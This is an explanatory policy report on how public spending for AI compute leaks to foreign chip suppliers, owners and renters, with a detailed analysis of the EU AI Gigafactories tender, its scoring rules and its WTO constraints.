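# When public AI compute and procurement subsidies end up building rival capacity

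## How public spending on AI computing can leak abroad

Governments pay for AI computing by building supercomputers, giving out vouchers for cloud time, or waiving taxes for companies that build data centres. These are demand-side subsidies, meaning public money that supports buying or using a product rather than making it. The recipients choose what to buy, and the best equipment often comes from another country. Leakage is the part of a subsidy's benefit that goes to foreign suppliers, owners or competitors.

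The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts "sovereign AI" projects, in which a government backs AI computing, models or data at home for strategic reasons. According to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the number rose from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Many of these governments want to depend less on foreign technology, but part of their spending leaks to the foreign firms they worry about.

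### What an AI data centre consists of

An AI data centre is a building full of servers. Each server holds several accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, and fast networking connects the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The data centre also needs transformers, backup generators, batteries and cooling equipment, as well as land, the building shell and a grid connection.

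Different firms sell each layer. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators, and manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply memory, and Dell and HPE sell finished servers. *Compute*, a chapter in a 2025 World Bank report, puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips (GPUs, the most common accelerators) at 92% in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the main "hyperscalers", hold two-thirds of the market for renting computing power over the internet. Europe's largest home-grown cloud company, OVHcloud, took in about $1 billion in 2024, compared with $117 billion for Amazon's cloud arm. Other companies, such as Equinix and Digital Realty, provide only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own servers.

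Computing hardware accounts for most of the cost of building a large American AI data center. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's later estimate, in *The finances of AI* (May 2026), is $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Electricity makes up most of the running cost, at roughly $590 million a year based on the inputs Epoch AI published for this estimate (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers at 71% of capacity, and 14% extra power for cooling and losses).

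Servers also age faster than buildings. To spread the up-front cost over time, Epoch AI counts 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings. A country without a chip industry has to pay foreign suppliers again each time it replaces the servers.

### How governments pay

Public compute is computing capacity that a government builds, buys or pays others to provide. Projects vary widely in size. France added 112 AMD chips to a national supercomputer for €25 million, while Abu Dhabi has a $3.54 billion cloud project that runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Public compute also includes vouchers. South Korea has given start-ups credits worth up to $33,000 to spend on local cloud platforms. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, use the term "outsourced provision" for cases where a government contracts the work out. They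 acknowledge that this is the quickest route but warn that it can entrench the dominant sellers and leave officials with too little understanding of what they are buying.

A purchase commitment, also called offtake, is a promise to buy a set amount of a product or service once it exists. A chip start-up can show the promise to investors, and the government pays only on delivery. Purchase commitments suit products that have no customers yet.

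Data-centre incentives give builders tax exemptions, cheap land or discounted power. Most US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI's cost model sets that tax at zero. The government covers part of the cost, but the owner makes nearly all the decisions, including whose chips to install and who may rent them.

### Four channels

Benefits can leave the country through four channels, often at the same site. In the supply channel, foreign firms sell the equipment. In the ownership channel, foreign firms own or run the site, collect the profit and answer to their own government. In the use channel, foreign competitors rent the capacity. For example, a subsidised data centre in France could belong to a French company and still be used at night to train a foreign rival's model. In the learning channel, the orders lower a foreign producer's costs, because unit costs usually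 fall as a producer's total output grows (learning by doing), and the producer keeps that advantage after the subsidy ends.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) makes a related distinction between how much AI computing is located in a country, the nationality of the data-centre owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. It covers nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. The nationality of the owners corresponds to the ownership channel, and that of the vendors to the supply channel. Use is much harder for outsiders to observe. The World Bank notes that cloud companies guard the details of their infrastructure as strategic assets, and customer lists are among the most sensitive of those details.

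Leakage through foreign ownership can be larger than it looks in national statistics, which record activity where it happens. Toohey, in *Australia's Data Centre Boom (the Counterview)*, expects hyperscalers to treat an Australian site as a cost centre, with the parent company reimbursing its costs plus a thin margin, while the profit from cloud services and models is booked wherever the parent keeps its intellectual property. Fast depreciation of the chips would offset much of the profit left in Australia. Toohey is an investment strategist arguing a case and offers no company accounts as evidence, but the mechanism is familiar in corporate tax.

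### The arithmetic of the supply channel

Of the four channels, supply is the easiest to calculate. Split the cost of a site into items. Let sᵢ be an item's share of the total cost and fᵢ the share of that item's value that firms earn abroad. The foreign share of spending is then

L = Σ sᵢ × fᵢ

With round numbers, chosen for illustration:

| Item | Share of cost (s) | Share earned abroad (f) | Foreign revenue per 100 spent |
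|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and networking | 60% | 90% | 54 |
| Power and cooling | 15% | 40% | 6 |
| Buildings | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 62.5 |

The policy caused only part of the 62.5 in foreign revenue, since some of the sites would have been built anyway. Additionality is the share of supported investment that would not have happened without the support. If additionality is one half, the policy caused 31.25 of foreign revenue per 100 spent.

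For a country that makes no servers, L is higher. *The state of Australian business investment in 2026* (2026), from the Australian economic think tank CEDA, puts servers and GPUs at 68% of the cost of a typical new data centre, networking at 7%, electrical systems at 5% and cooling at 4%. Nearly all of this equipment is imported. Together these items come to 84 per 100 spent, or 42 if additionality is one half. The building, which the table put at a quarter of the cost, is about 2.5% in Toohey's breakdown.

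These Australian shares are less certain than they look. CEDA took them from Toohey's firm, Yarra Capital Management, which describes them as an estimated composite based on Epoch AI's American model and adjusted to Australian building costs. CEDA's figures therefore do not independently confirm Epoch AI's. HSBC's economists, who start from the effect on GDP, provide better support. They estimate that imports cancel nearly 85% of the gain from data-centre investment, according to Financial Newswire's *Data centres ‘barely boosting’ Australia’s growth*. CommBank's *Australia’s data centre boom* (2026) estimates that the boom adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

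The division between power equipment and buildings is less certain. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate from the brokerage Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of spending, with generators and turbines near 6%, transformers 5%, backup power 4% and cooling another 4%. That is far above the 9% in the Australian composite. The difference has a limited effect on how much money leaves the country, because on Epoch AI's earlier split, a country that imports all its computing hardware and makes everything else itself still sends 68% of its spending abroad.

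Running costs slightly reduce the share of spending that leaks abroad. If a site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, all of the running cost is spent domestically, and the servers last five years, then an 84% leak on construction becomes 75% over those five years. A landlord who leases the hall to tenants with their own servers has a much smaller import bill. Without servers and networking, imports make up 9 of the remaining 25 in the Australian figures, or 36%. The tenants still import the servers, so the country's total import bill is the same.

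The calculation is quite different for the United States because f measures value rather than customs declarations. A GPU made in Taiwan enters America as an import, but much of its price goes to Nvidia in California. Bernstein estimates that foundries (the factories that make chips), memory makers and the makers of chip-factory equipment each take 3–4% of a data centre's cost. If all these suppliers were foreign, their combined share would be 9–12%. Server assembly and electrical gear would add to that.

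The public spending to compare with the leak also depends on the form of support. When a government buys a supercomputer for 100, all 100 is public money. When it offers a tax break worth 10 on an investment of 100, the same formula with the illustrative shares still gives 31.25 of extra foreign revenue, about three times what the treasury gave up. On average, half of the tax break goes to owners of sites that would have been built there anyway. If the owner is foreign, that money leaks abroad too, and the formula doesn't include it.

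Additionality is the least certain number here, and a chip shortage makes it harder to estimate. CNAS analysts describe chip production as a binding constraint on the AI build-out in 2026. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2026) reports signs of the same constraint in trade data, with export prices in economies like South Korea and Taiwan rising faster than export volumes as parts of the supply chain run out of capacity. When factories are full, another government order mostly takes chips from other buyers and pushes up the price, so it makes sense to give each item its own additionality. If it is one fifth for accelerators and networking and one half for the rest, the 31.25 in the example falls to about 15. Suppliers still gain from the higher price on everything they sell.

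### Who supplies government projects

The best cross-country evidence comes from the CNAS index in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which tracks 185 projects with data to June 2026. Infrastructure makes up 59% of them (roughly 110), and Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of those infrastructure projects (about 50). More than three-fifths of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects involve one.

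These numbers depend on what the researchers chose to count. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the methodology document, excludes the United States and China. To qualify, a project must have a documented government instrument (such as a contract or law), a material contribution, an explicit aim of treating AI capacity as a strategic asset, and real AI content. It must date from December 2022 or later, and any infrastructure must be in the country or region. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million. CNAS excludes contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf AI services for routine office use, where foreign suppliers presumably do at least as well as in the projects it counts. It counts as a "partner" any company whose technology the project critically depends on, even without a formal partnership.

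The 45% is a share of projects, not of money or chips, so the French purchase of 112 chips counts as much as Abu Dhabi's thousands. Nvidia's actual share is probably at least that high, since some entries, such as a planned Spanish AI centre for health research, do not specify an accelerator. Spending figures would be more informative, but governments disclose them inconsistently, and CNAS adds announced plans to money already spent. On that rough measure, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the total, so the terms those two governments negotiate matter more than those of the average project.

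Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, cite reports that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. They found Nvidia leading or supporting "AI factories" (pre-designed computing sites) in 25 countries. They also think Nvidia is seeking government customers to replace the hyperscalers, its biggest customers, which are designing their own chips.

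Projects have moved somewhat away from foreign partners, with the share that disclose none rising from 31% to 37% between April and June 2026. The US government treats public spending that leaks from other countries as an export opportunity. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a programme the Department of Commerce has opened, in which American companies form consortia and compete for federal support to sell bundled AI packages abroad.

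### Rules against leakage, and the trade law that limits them

A government that wants to keep more of the benefit can attach conditions to its money. A local-content rule requires that a set share of a product's value or parts be made in the country. An eligibility rule limits who may receive the money or take part, usually by nationality, ownership or control. Local-content rules affect the supply and learning channels, while eligibility rules affect ownership and use. Requiring only that the servers be in the country closes none of these four channels. Abu Dhabi's project meets that requirement, but Oracle runs the cloud on Nvidia's chips.

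World Trade Organization (WTO) law is stricter about local-content rules. Under Article III of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, once a foreign product has cleared customs, a government may not give it worse conditions of sale or use than a like domestic product. The WTO's subsidies agreement also bans subsidies that depend on using domestic over imported goods. A complaining country does not have to prove that such a subsidy hurt its industry, and a government that loses the case must withdraw the subsidy without delay. A tax break open only to data centres with domestically made servers would clearly violate these rules.

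Article III does allow governments to subsidise only domestic producers. A ministry may therefore give a grant to the national chip maker, within the general limits on subsidies, but may not pay data-centre owners to prefer that maker's chips.

The main exception to the equal-treatment rule covers goods that a government buys for its own purposes and not for commercial resale, so a defence ministry can insist on a domestic supercomputer. But WTO judges refused to apply the exception to renewable-energy programmes in Ontario and India, because the authorities bought electricity while discriminating against foreign generating equipment. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agency that buys computing time and demands domestic chips.

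Many richer countries have also given up part of this freedom by joining the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement. Its members include the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain, but not China or India. Members must open covered contracts to one another's suppliers on equal terms and may not demand local content in them. The agreement covers only contracts above a set value, and only the agencies, goods and services that each member has listed. It also has a national security exception, which a government with a sensitive AI project would naturally turn to.

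Trade rules make it easier for a government to exclude foreign cloud companies from a voucher scheme than to dictate whose chips the servers contain. Renting out computing time is a service, and the WTO's services agreement requires equal treatment only in sectors a country has agreed to open, with government purchases again excluded. The ban on subsidies tied to domestic products applies to goods. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of rising demands on European ownership and location. The Act falls largely under the looser rules for services.

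### Does leakage matter?

Spending that leaks abroad is arguably not a problem if the aim is to get computing power to researchers and start-ups, because the cheapest good chip serves them best, whoever makes it. If domestic chips cost 50% more for the same performance, a fixed budget buys users a third less computing. The World Bank goes further, arguing that computing power trades easily across borders, so governments should compare a local data centre with regional hubs and imported cloud services.

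Some macroeconomic evidence supports this view. A European Central Bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements cites a fivefold rise over a decade in euro-area payments to owners of American intellectual property. The speaker reads this as a sign that investment in the leading countries raises productivity elsewhere too, so not everyone has to invest as much. *The impact of China's industrial rise on the euro area* (Amicucci, Gnocato and colleagues, 2026) simulates stronger Chinese competition and finds that EU output rises in the short term because consumers and factories get cheaper goods. The model covers Chinese industry in general and does not fit scarce, expensive chips very well. The gain is also short-term, whereas worries about leakage mostly concern what happens later.

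The security worry became concrete in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. A domestic data centre would not have restored those models, but it could have kept others running, which is roughly the form of sovereignty that Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can reach. Installed chips mostly keep working after the seller's government changes its policy, while a rented service can stop the same day. For this reason, ownership seems more urgent than supply, at least until the chips need replacing. Supply has its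 own risks. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

*What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) suggests judging the spending by the bargaining power it buys, meaning the demands a government can credibly make because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. By that test, a data centre full of the same Nvidia chips that everyone else has adds nothing, even if very little of the spending leaks abroad. Land, water and power for data centres are scarce and could add something, but a government that offers a tax holiday and discounted electricity gives that value to the investor. Christoph would often prefer cheaper tools, such as buying jointly with neighbours or signing contracts with several vendors. Using bargaining power also weakens it. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019,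 the Koreans found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan.

The lost-learning argument depends on circumstances more than the other arguments do. A common rule of thumb is that a producer's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total output doubles, so that cost = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b), where c₀ is the cost at an output of Q₀. If the fall is 20% per doubling, b is about 0.32. An order that adds 1% to the total output of a company as large as Nvidia lowers its unit cost by about 0.3%, which hardly strengthens it. The same order might double the lifetime output of a small domestic chip maker and cut its unit cost by a fifth. The harm from a leaked order therefore comes mainly from the learning a domestic newcomer misses, and very little learning is lost if no newcomer could have filled the order.

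## The European Union's AI Gigafactories tender

The EU wants up to seven "AI Gigafactories", data centres several times as powerful as its best AI supercomputer. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and its partner countries jointly buy supercomputers, opened the competition to build them on 30 July 2026. The terms are in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC JU already supports smaller "AI Factories", supercomputers with services for AI companies and researchers. Regulation 2026/150, which EU governments adopted in January 2026, extended EuroHPC JU's remit to Gigafactories.

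### What the EU promises to buy

Private consortia will finance, build and run the sites, and the public side commits to buying computing time as an early customer. Once a site opens, the EU pays in instalments over five years for a guaranteed share of its computing time, at a price the consortium fixed in its bid. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. This covers accelerators, other processors, memory, storage, networking, racks, dedicated cooling and software, but not the building, the wider power supply or the running costs.

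The host country, alone or together with other countries, must at least match the EU's payment. If the states offer more than the EU, they either reduce their offer to match or buy the extra computing time under the normal limits on state aid. In the standard case, public buyers together pay at most 34% of the equipment cost.

How much computing time the public payments would buy depends on the bids, but Epoch AI's cost model can be used for a rough estimate. Building a one-gigawatt site and running it for five years costs about $48.5 billion. Public payments covering 34% of the $30 billion of equipment come to $10.2 billion, or 21% of the total cost. Spreading the cost of the buildings over fifteen years instead of five raises the share to 26%, while including the operator's profit and interest would lower it. The public would get perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the computing time, and the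 consortium would sell the rest.

Regulation 2026/150 also allowed the EU to pay part of the equipment bill up front. In guidance before the tender, EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between upfront payment and a purchase commitment paid in instalments, and planned to enlarge the instalments to compensate for the delay. The final tender offers only the purchase commitment, with fixed sums. At a 10% cost of capital, five yearly payments of €40 million are worth about €152 million on opening day. The builder therefore gets less help than the headline €200 million, although a guaranteed public customer should also make borrowing easier.

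The public buyers want a mix of managed platforms for developers and ready-made AI services for public administrations and small firms, rather than bare chips. The split is half and half at medium-sized sites and 60% platforms to 40% services at large ones. The definition of ready-made services allows commercial AI models and does not mention their origin, so some of this money could pay for foreign models as well as foreign chips.

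### Firm money and money that awaits the next budget

The tender has two lots, one for medium and one for large sites, and each site grows in two phases. EuroHPC JU measures size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU payment per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
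| Minimum total size, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU total, phase 1 (firm) | €400 million | €600 million |
| EU total, phase 2 (not firm) | up to €1.6 billion | up to €2.4 billion |

Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to mobilise over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion of private money. Only the phase 1 funding, about €2 billion of the public money, is firm. It consists of €1 billion from the EU budget that ends in 2027 and at least as much from the states. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which EU governments and the European Parliament still have to agree.

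Bidders carry much of the budget risk. They must offer a binding roadmap to the phase 2 size and base their financial projections on receiving the phase 2 payments in full. Phase 1 must open within 18 months of signing. If the phase 2 money arrives, bidders have up to 12 months to finish the expansion.

The tender's size requirements can be met with fewer chips than they suggest. The Council of the EU (2025) described Gigafactories as having more than 100,000 advanced chips, against 25,000 in the largest AI Factory. The tender keeps the 100,000 figure but counts in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. EuroHPC JU rates a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at 7.26 H100s, so about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips would meet the final minimum for a large site, and about 3,400 would be enough to open a medium one.

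A site built to the minimum may not qualify for the full EU payment of €200 million. EuroHPC JU expects a large site to need 20–50 megawatts in phase 1. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the equipment would cost $0.6–1.5 billion, and a 17% EU contribution would be roughly $100–255 million. Efficient new chips push a site towards the bottom of that range, so a consortium that wants the full payment has a reason to buy more chips than the minimum, or more expensive ones.

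### Who may bid and who may rent

EuroHPC JU restricted participation on security grounds and declared that the WTO's procurement agreement does not apply. Firms may take part if they come from the EU, countries associated with EU research programmes, OECD members, or countries that have signed certain technology partnerships with the EU. Eligible countries include the United States, Japan, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The rules cover consortium members and subcontractors, but generally not companies that only sell equipment to the site.

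Every bid needs a coordinator that EU entities or citizens control. Under EuroHPC JU's definition, veto rights, board seats and financial or commercial links can count as control, not just majority ownership, and EuroHPC JU traces ownership up to the ultimate owner. The coordinator must actually lead the project. The hosting entity, which runs the site, must be established in a member state, but the tender does not apply a matching control test to it.

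The limits on foreign ownership are looser than early reports suggested. *EU AI facility projects open to foreign participants* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would admit foreign firms as long as European investors held the majority. In the July 2026 specifications, the control test applies to the coordinator, which may be only one of the bidding company's shareholders. Foreign investors could apparently own a large part of a Gigafactory and collect the same share of its profit. The main check is that a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the funding states, must authorise substantial later changes of ownership.

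The rules on operations are stricter. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must run the critical systems inside the EU. Operational data must stay in the EU under the law of a member state, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations to firms established outside the EU.

The tender lets a consortium sign up "anchor customers", including hyperscalers, who run their own services on the capacity they rent. Those services are exempt from the sovereignty and data-residency conditions. EuroHPC JU reasons that hyperscalers and specialised cloud companies can help a site open early and cover its costs, especially in phase 1. Bidders must present a time-bound plan for widening the customer base, but the tender does not cap how much an anchor customer may rent. On the rough estimate above, three-quarters or more of a site's time is for sale, so an American cloud company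 could rent most of a European-controlled Gigafactory and sell services from it under American law.

The operator must still screen access requests for the entire site, which EuroHPC JU explicitly says includes capacity that hyperscalers manage or resell. The governance body must approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the Union's security, interests or autonomy. These checks could keep out a hostile military laboratory, but they do much less to prevent commercial leakage, since a German manufacturer renting from a hyperscaler inside the Gigafactory would pass any screening and the hyperscaler would still earn the margin.

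### What European hardware is worth in the scoring

The specifications only encourage bidders to "consider" European hardware solutions by phase 2, and bidders may propose European chips if they judge them mature and competitive enough. EuroHPC JU is firmer on software and expects a European-controlled stack to be in use within four years of opening.

Evaluators can reward European hardware mainly under the heading "EU added value". Part 1 of the evaluation scores each bid out of 100, with 40% for technical quality, 20% for potential impact and 40% for financial feasibility. EU added value accounts for 60 of the 100 impact points, so it is worth up to 12 points of the part 1 score. A bid needs 35 of the 60 to pass, which is worth 7 points, so full marks add 5 points to a bare pass. Those points also depend on the software stack, data residency, control of operations and the use of EU-funded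 research, so a bidder using only Nvidia chips could still collect most of them.

The technical criterion also has 15 points for chip benchmarks, which test speed in training and running large models. They are worth 6 points in part 1, and because the pass mark is 10 of 15, passing bids can differ by at most 2 of those points. Although the benchmarks count for less than EU added value in the scoring, they can eliminate a bid for performing worse than its rivals. Evaluators award the benchmark points relative to the best bid in the same lot, so a bid that averages less than two-thirds of the best performance falls below 10 and is eliminated. A bid that uses less European hardware than its rivals is not eliminated in this way.

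Part 2 then measures value for money:

Final score = 0.5 × X1 + 0.25 × X2 + 0.25 × X3

X1 is the part 1 score, so everything in part 1 counts half. The 5 points for EU added value shrink to 2.5. X2 combines the number of H100-equivalents (up to 50 points) with the range and quality of services (up to 50). X3 is the price per unit of performance, and the cheapest bid gets 100:

X3 = 100 × (lowest price in the lot) / (bidder's price)

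To find a bidder's price, evaluators divide the hourly charge for a chip by the chip's index score, then average the platform and service prices, weighted by the lot's proportions. A chip with an index of 2 has to rent for about 28% of the price of a Vera Rubin chip to tie with it.

| | Most it can add to the final score | Gap between the minimum and full marks |
|---|---|---|
| EU added value | 6 | 2.5 |
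| Chip benchmarks | 3 | 1 |
| Number of H100-equivalents | 12.5 | 10 |
| Range and quality of services | 12.5 | no fixed minimum |
| Price per unit of performance | 25 | no fixed minimum |

Suppose two bids for a medium site are identical except for their hardware. Bid A uses Nvidia chips and gets the minimum for EU added value. Bid B uses European hardware, earns every available point for it, and charges 20% more for the same performance.

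| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| X1, part 1 score | 75 | 80 |
| X2, size and services | 90 | 90 |
| X3, price | 100 | 83.3 |
| Final score | 85.0 | 83.3 |

Bid B loses. The break-even premium is about 11%, assuming evaluators give the full 5 points for hardware, which is generous given how many other things are scored under the same heading. Bidder A could also erase B's hardware advantage by building more capacity. In phase 1 of a medium site, each additional 12,500 H100-equivalents (about 1,700 Vera Rubin chips) adds 2.5 points to the final score, up to a total of 50,000 H100-equivalents.

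The index itself is a calculation from vendors' specifications. For each number format p that AI chips use, from 32-bit down to 4-bit, EuroHPC JU estimates speed as

P[p] = 1 / (1/(I[p] × BW/f) + 1/C[p])

C is the chip's computing speed in that format, and BW is the rate at which it reads its memory. I is a fixed number of operations per byte, and f is fixed at 0.001. A chip scores low if either its memory or its arithmetic is slow. For an H100 in 8-bit format, Nvidia's published figures give a memory limit of 1,675 trillion operations a second and a computing limit of 1,979 trillion, which combine to about 907 trillion. Weighting all the formats gives about 502, close to the official baseline of 501.08.

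The weights are 35% for 16-bit formats, 37.5% for 8-bit, 22.5% for 4-bit and 5% for 32-bit. The H100 scores zero for 4-bit, which helps explain why newer chips score so much higher. The 64-bit arithmetic that most scientific supercomputing needs has no weight.

### Do the rules favour Nvidia?

The Spanish newspaper Economía Digital reported on 19 November 2026, in *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA*, that Brussels is demanding more powerful chips, which pushes consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive ones and makes it harder for Spain to compete with Germany, Italy and Greece. Two weeks earlier, EuroHPC JU had told bidders that the content of the published documents had not changed.

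EuroHPC JU wrote the July rules to "privilege and reward" the latest technology, and the benchmark test can eliminate a bid that falls too far behind. A consortium that planned to use last year's chips would have good reason to upgrade if it heard that a rival in its lot was buying Vera Rubin.

They favour the newest chips more than they favour Nvidia, though. AMD's MI455X scores 6.80 on the index, so a bidder using it would need a price about 6% below Vera Rubin's to tie on value. Google's current TPU scores 3.34 and would tie at a bit less than half Vera Rubin's price. Competition among these three suppliers could save the EU money without directing any of its spending to a European chip maker.

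The price formula for phase 2 has the same bias. Public buyers will pay the phase 1 price per unit of performance, adjusted by

P(new) = P(old) × (0.8 × inflation ratio × computing-price ratio + 0.2)

The computing-price ratio tracks what cloud companies charge for Nvidia's GB200, AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU v7 chips. If inflation adds 4% and rental prices for those chips fall by 30%, the EU's price falls by about 22%. This is a sensible protection for the buyer, but it also means that a site that installs European chips in phase 2 has to match the falling price of American ones.

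### How much goes to foreign suppliers

If the EU pays €200 million for phase 1 of a large site and that covers exactly 17% of the equipment cost, the equipment costs €200 million / 0.17 = €1.18 billion. Member states match the €200 million, so the public total is €400 million. If 80% of the equipment by value comes from abroad, foreign suppliers receive €941 million, or about €2.35 for each public euro.

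The 80% import share is an assumption. In the Australian figures in the previous section, nearly all data-centre equipment comes from abroad, but European firms can supply more of the racks, cooling and software, which all count as equipment here. At 60%, foreign suppliers would get €1.76 per public euro, and at 90% they would get €2.65. For any given import share, the ratio is lowest at the 17% cap, because public buyers normally pay no more than 34% of the equipment cost. If the same site bought €2 billion of equipment with an 80% import share, the public payment would stay at €400 million and foreign suppliers would get €4 per public euro.

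Most of this is private money, and some of it would have gone to the same suppliers without the tender. If half of the investment happens only because of the tender, the policy adds about €1.18 of foreign revenue per public euro, and probably less during a chip shortage.

Additionality also depends on the customers. A site rented mainly to a hyperscaler probably replaces capacity the hyperscaler would have built or rented elsewhere, perhaps also in Europe. A site that serves European start-ups that could not otherwise find chips adds more.

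At the 17% cap, the EU would pay out its full €5 billion only if the consortia spent €29.4 billion on equipment alone. That is nearly all of the €30 billion that the Commission hopes to mobilise for buildings and equipment together. Unless the consortia invest far more than €30 billion, the EU will pay out less than €5 billion.

The Commission has tried to secure a supply of foreign chips. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that consortia can obtain advanced chips, while leaving room for European suppliers. Bidders can also earn points for supply-chain security by showing their own letters of intent with "key global technology providers". These letters are prudent for a builder worried about a shortage, but they would offer little protection if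 American export policy changed.

### JUPITER and the European processor

The benchmark for a Gigafactory is JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany with around 24,000 H100-equivalents of capacity. It is among the ten most powerful machines in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and a second European machine of its class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027. JUPITER is public in a way the Gigafactories will not be, since EuroHPC JU and German authorities paid for the machine itself, but its AI capacity still comes from Nvidia chips.

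In 2018, the EU began funding the European Processor Initiative to develop a European processor. The French company SiPearl designed the initiative's main product, Rhea, a general-purpose processor for supercomputers, not an accelerator. In 2025, years later than planned, SiPearl sent the first version to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. Rhea is meant for a smaller part of JUPITER that handles conventional scientific work.

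The chip could serve as a host processor alongside a Gigafactory's accelerators, which might earn a few points for EU added value, but it could not supply the H100-equivalents that a bidder needs. Other European projects are developing accelerators, but EuroHPC JU's index table lists chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google and no European ones. A newcomer may submit its own calculation for evaluators to check, but its sponsor would also have to predict benchmark results for phase 2 at a scale where the chip had probably never run.

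### Demand and delays

Companies showed great interest in building gigafactories at first. In 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the private sector's response "overwhelming". These offers to build are little guide to how much computing time European companies would buy, and firm estimates of that are scarce.

EuroHPC JU's rules suggest that it has some doubt about demand. Bids earn credit for letters of intent from customers, and must include plans for lower demand than expected and for dependence on a few large clients. The exception for hyperscalers makes most sense if EuroHPC JU feared that European users would not fill the sites in the first years.

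National funding has been a more immediate problem. Under Regulation 2026/150, states had to commit their share before the tender opened, and a bid for a site in a country without a commitment is ineligible. When the tender came out, the annex meant to list these commitments was blank. Bertuzzi and Crofts (2026), in *EU’s AI ‘gigafactories’ project plagued by tech and budgetary bottlenecks*, had warned in April that budget constraints, delays and dependence on Nvidia could stall the plan. EuroHPC JU had aimed to open the tender in February.

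Spain and Portugal are still far short of the public money they may need for phase 2. Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) reports that the two governments committed €200 million for phase 1, the amount required for a large site. In phase 2, the states would have to match up to €800 million for a large site or €400 million for a medium one, but Spain had secured only another €50 million.

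Bids were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that on 22 October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline isn't strong evidence of failure, since consortia with billions at stake and up to 300 pages to write tend to submit close to the deadline. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their budget procedures. It also cancelled all drafts and bids in the system and told consortia to resubmit.

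The deadline for Lot 2 remained 3 December. EuroHPC JU treats bids as confidential and will not release award information until it has notified the bidders, so the number and quality of the bids may not be officially known for some time. Before the extensions, eWeek reported that winners were expected in early 2027.

### Should Europe buy the best chips?

The digital-policy group Open Future, one of the scheme's critics, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that using public money as guaranteed demand is a risky way to pursue sovereignty. The public pays for part of a private site's business and gets five years of computing time, but it does not get a machine. Unless the consortium has made good progress on European software, little European technology will remain when the contract ends. The chips will need replacing at about the same time, and the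 new ones will probably be American too.

Stan (2026) criticizes the tender in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, pointing out that only about €1 billion has been committed and that the chips are still American.

Defenders can reply that EuroHPC JU was strict about the right things. A site under European control with its own staff would keep running if Washington restricted a cloud service or a model, as it did in June 2026. If the aim is to let European firms train competitive models soon, buying slower chips because they are European would defeat it. Phase 1 has to open within 18 months of signing, and no European accelerator is an obvious candidate for an order that large on that schedule, so European chip makers lose little opportunity to learn in phase 1.

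A strict local-content rule would also conflict with the WTO rulings on Ontario and India, because EuroHPC JU is buying computing time, not chips. Encouraging the use of European chips is easier to defend than requiring it.

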